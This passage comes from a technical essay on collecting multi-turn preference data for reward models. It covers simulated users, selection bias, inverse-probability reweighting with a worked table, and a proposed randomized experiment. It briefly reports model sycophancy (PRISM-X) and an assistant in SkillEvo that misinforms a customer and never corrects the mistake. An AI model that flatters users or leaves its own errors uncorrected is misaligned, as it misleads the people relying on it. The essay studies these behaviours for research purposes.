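The simulated user's sycophancy is a particular problem here. Rejected responses need continuations mainly because a real user might object to them, and a simulated user who thanks the model for the five-egg recipe makes that branch look as good as the other. Zhang and colleagues scored the final result against a known correct answer, which protects the label from this problem but doesn't make the simulated message a realistic context for the next comparison.

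Errors in how simulated users behave can also accumulate. Wang and colleagues prove that their bound for differences between policies holds in the same form for differences between a simulator and real users, so early errors again matter most. In PRISM-X, for example, when a person became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next response, but with simulated users it tended to become less so. A long simulated conversation could therefore drift in a direction that a conversation with a person would not.

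GPT-4o is an old model, and a written profile is a simple way to control it. Ambati and colleagues built a more constrained student, whose program keeps a record of what the student knows and changes it only when the tutor's feedback warrants it. In 40 test cases, feedback that addressed the gap in the student's knowledge changed the record every time, while irrelevant feedback or a bare request to try again never did. Telling the student the final answer raised its score on that problem to 82.5%, but it scored 7.5% once the answer was no longer available. Human checkers also judged the student's replies, with less favourable results. Among replies that reached the relevant step and got a majority verdict, 21 were consistent with the student's assigned knowledge and 10 violated it. Even a perfectly consistent student might not behave like a real one, and the test included no real students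 for comparison.

For now, simulators seem more useful for estimating whether a response leads to a good result than for supplying the missing human reactions. A project could use simulators to find promising branches and then ask people to write the messages in those branches.

### Reweighting the conversations that already exist

Selection makes a history more or less common by a factor that the earlier formula gives, so a developer can try to undo it by weighting each history by the inverse. If $p$ is the probability of the history without selection and $s$ the probability with it, the weight is

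$$\frac{p}{s} = \prod_t \frac{1}{2\,W(y_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $W$ is again the chance that the continued response beats another sample. In training, the weight multiplies the loss for comparisons made in that context.

With 30% flawed responses and a perfect rater, 9% of the continued responses are flawed. A flawed turn gets a weight of 0.30/0.09, or 3.3, and a sound one gets 0.70/0.91, or 0.77. For 10,000 conversations at the fourth comparison, the result is:

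| Flawed responses among the three so far | Conversations collected | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,536 | 0.46 | 34.3% |
| One | 2,236 | 2.0 | 44.1% |
| Two | 221 | 8.5 | 18.9% |
| Three | 7 | 37 | 2.7% |

The last column matches what unselected conversations would contain, so the correction works on average. But the seven worst conversations now count as 270, so if three of them happen to be about cake tins, that topic will have a large effect on what the reward model learns.

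A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted conversations that would give about the same precision. Here it is about 2,700 out of 10,000, and by the eighth comparison it falls to about 490. With the 75% rater, whose selection is weaker, it is still about 8,200 at the fourth comparison. Reweighting therefore loses the least precision when there is little to correct.

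In practice the developer also has to estimate $W$, usually with a reward model. If a response wins one comparison in ten but the model predicts one in twenty, its weight doubles from 5 to 10. Three such errors in a row make the weight eight times too large. Capping the weights limits these errors but leaves part of the selection effect uncorrected. A project that had randomised which response continued the conversation on some turns would know each response's probability of being kept, given the pair shown, and would not have to estimate it.

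The weights should also reflect the contexts in which the finished model will be used. In the earlier example, where training lowers the share of flawed responses to 10%, a flawed turn needs a weight of only 0.10/0.09, or 1.1, instead of 3.3.

Reweighting can't help with a context that nobody collected, such as one that follows the five-egg answer. Other conversations may have continued from similar answers, and a developer can give those more weight, but this assumes that recovering from one arithmetic mistake is much like recovering from another. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a similar limit for candidate responses. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples, even from 21 models, left models close to where they had started on the values the researchers tested. When the researchers deliberately varied the candidates, the tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90%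 of the time.

### An experiment that would isolate the rule

The direct test is to collect two datasets that differ only in the continuation rule. The same annotators would talk to the same models, and the software would assign each new conversation to one of two groups. Conversations in the first group would always continue with the chosen response, while those in the second would continue with one of the two responses picked at random. In both groups, annotators would be asked which response is better and would learn which one stays only after choosing. Because the software assigns conversations rather than people, each annotator's taste would affect both groups equally.

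With 2,500 four-turn conversations per group, each dataset would have 10,000 comparisons. In the random group, half of the second-turn contexts, three quarters of the third-turn contexts and seven eighths of the fourth-turn contexts would contain at least one rejected response. That is about 5,300 contexts in total, compared with none in the other group.

The researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each dataset several times, because two training runs on identical data can differ. New participants, who don't know which policy they are using, would hold ordinary conversations with policies from both datasets. This would show whether training on bad contexts makes a policy worse in conversations where nothing has gone wrong.

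A separate test would plant an error early in the conversation and measure how well the policy recovers. It should include errors that users don't notice. In a useful example from *SkillEvo* (2026), an assistant wrongly tells a simulated customer that a renewed data package takes effect immediately. The customer believes it and asks whether the service will stop when the old package runs out. The assistant answers that question correctly but never returns to its first mistake. In other test conversations, the user should complain, sometimes about a correct answer. Detecting a rise in recovery from 50% to 55% with reasonable reliability would need about 1,600 planted errors per policy.

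If annotators could end a conversation early, those who drew a bad response would leave more often, and the contexts that the random rule was meant to supply would be missing again. Requiring a fixed number of turns prevents this, provided that researchers also count the people who abandon the task altogether and compare them with those who finish.
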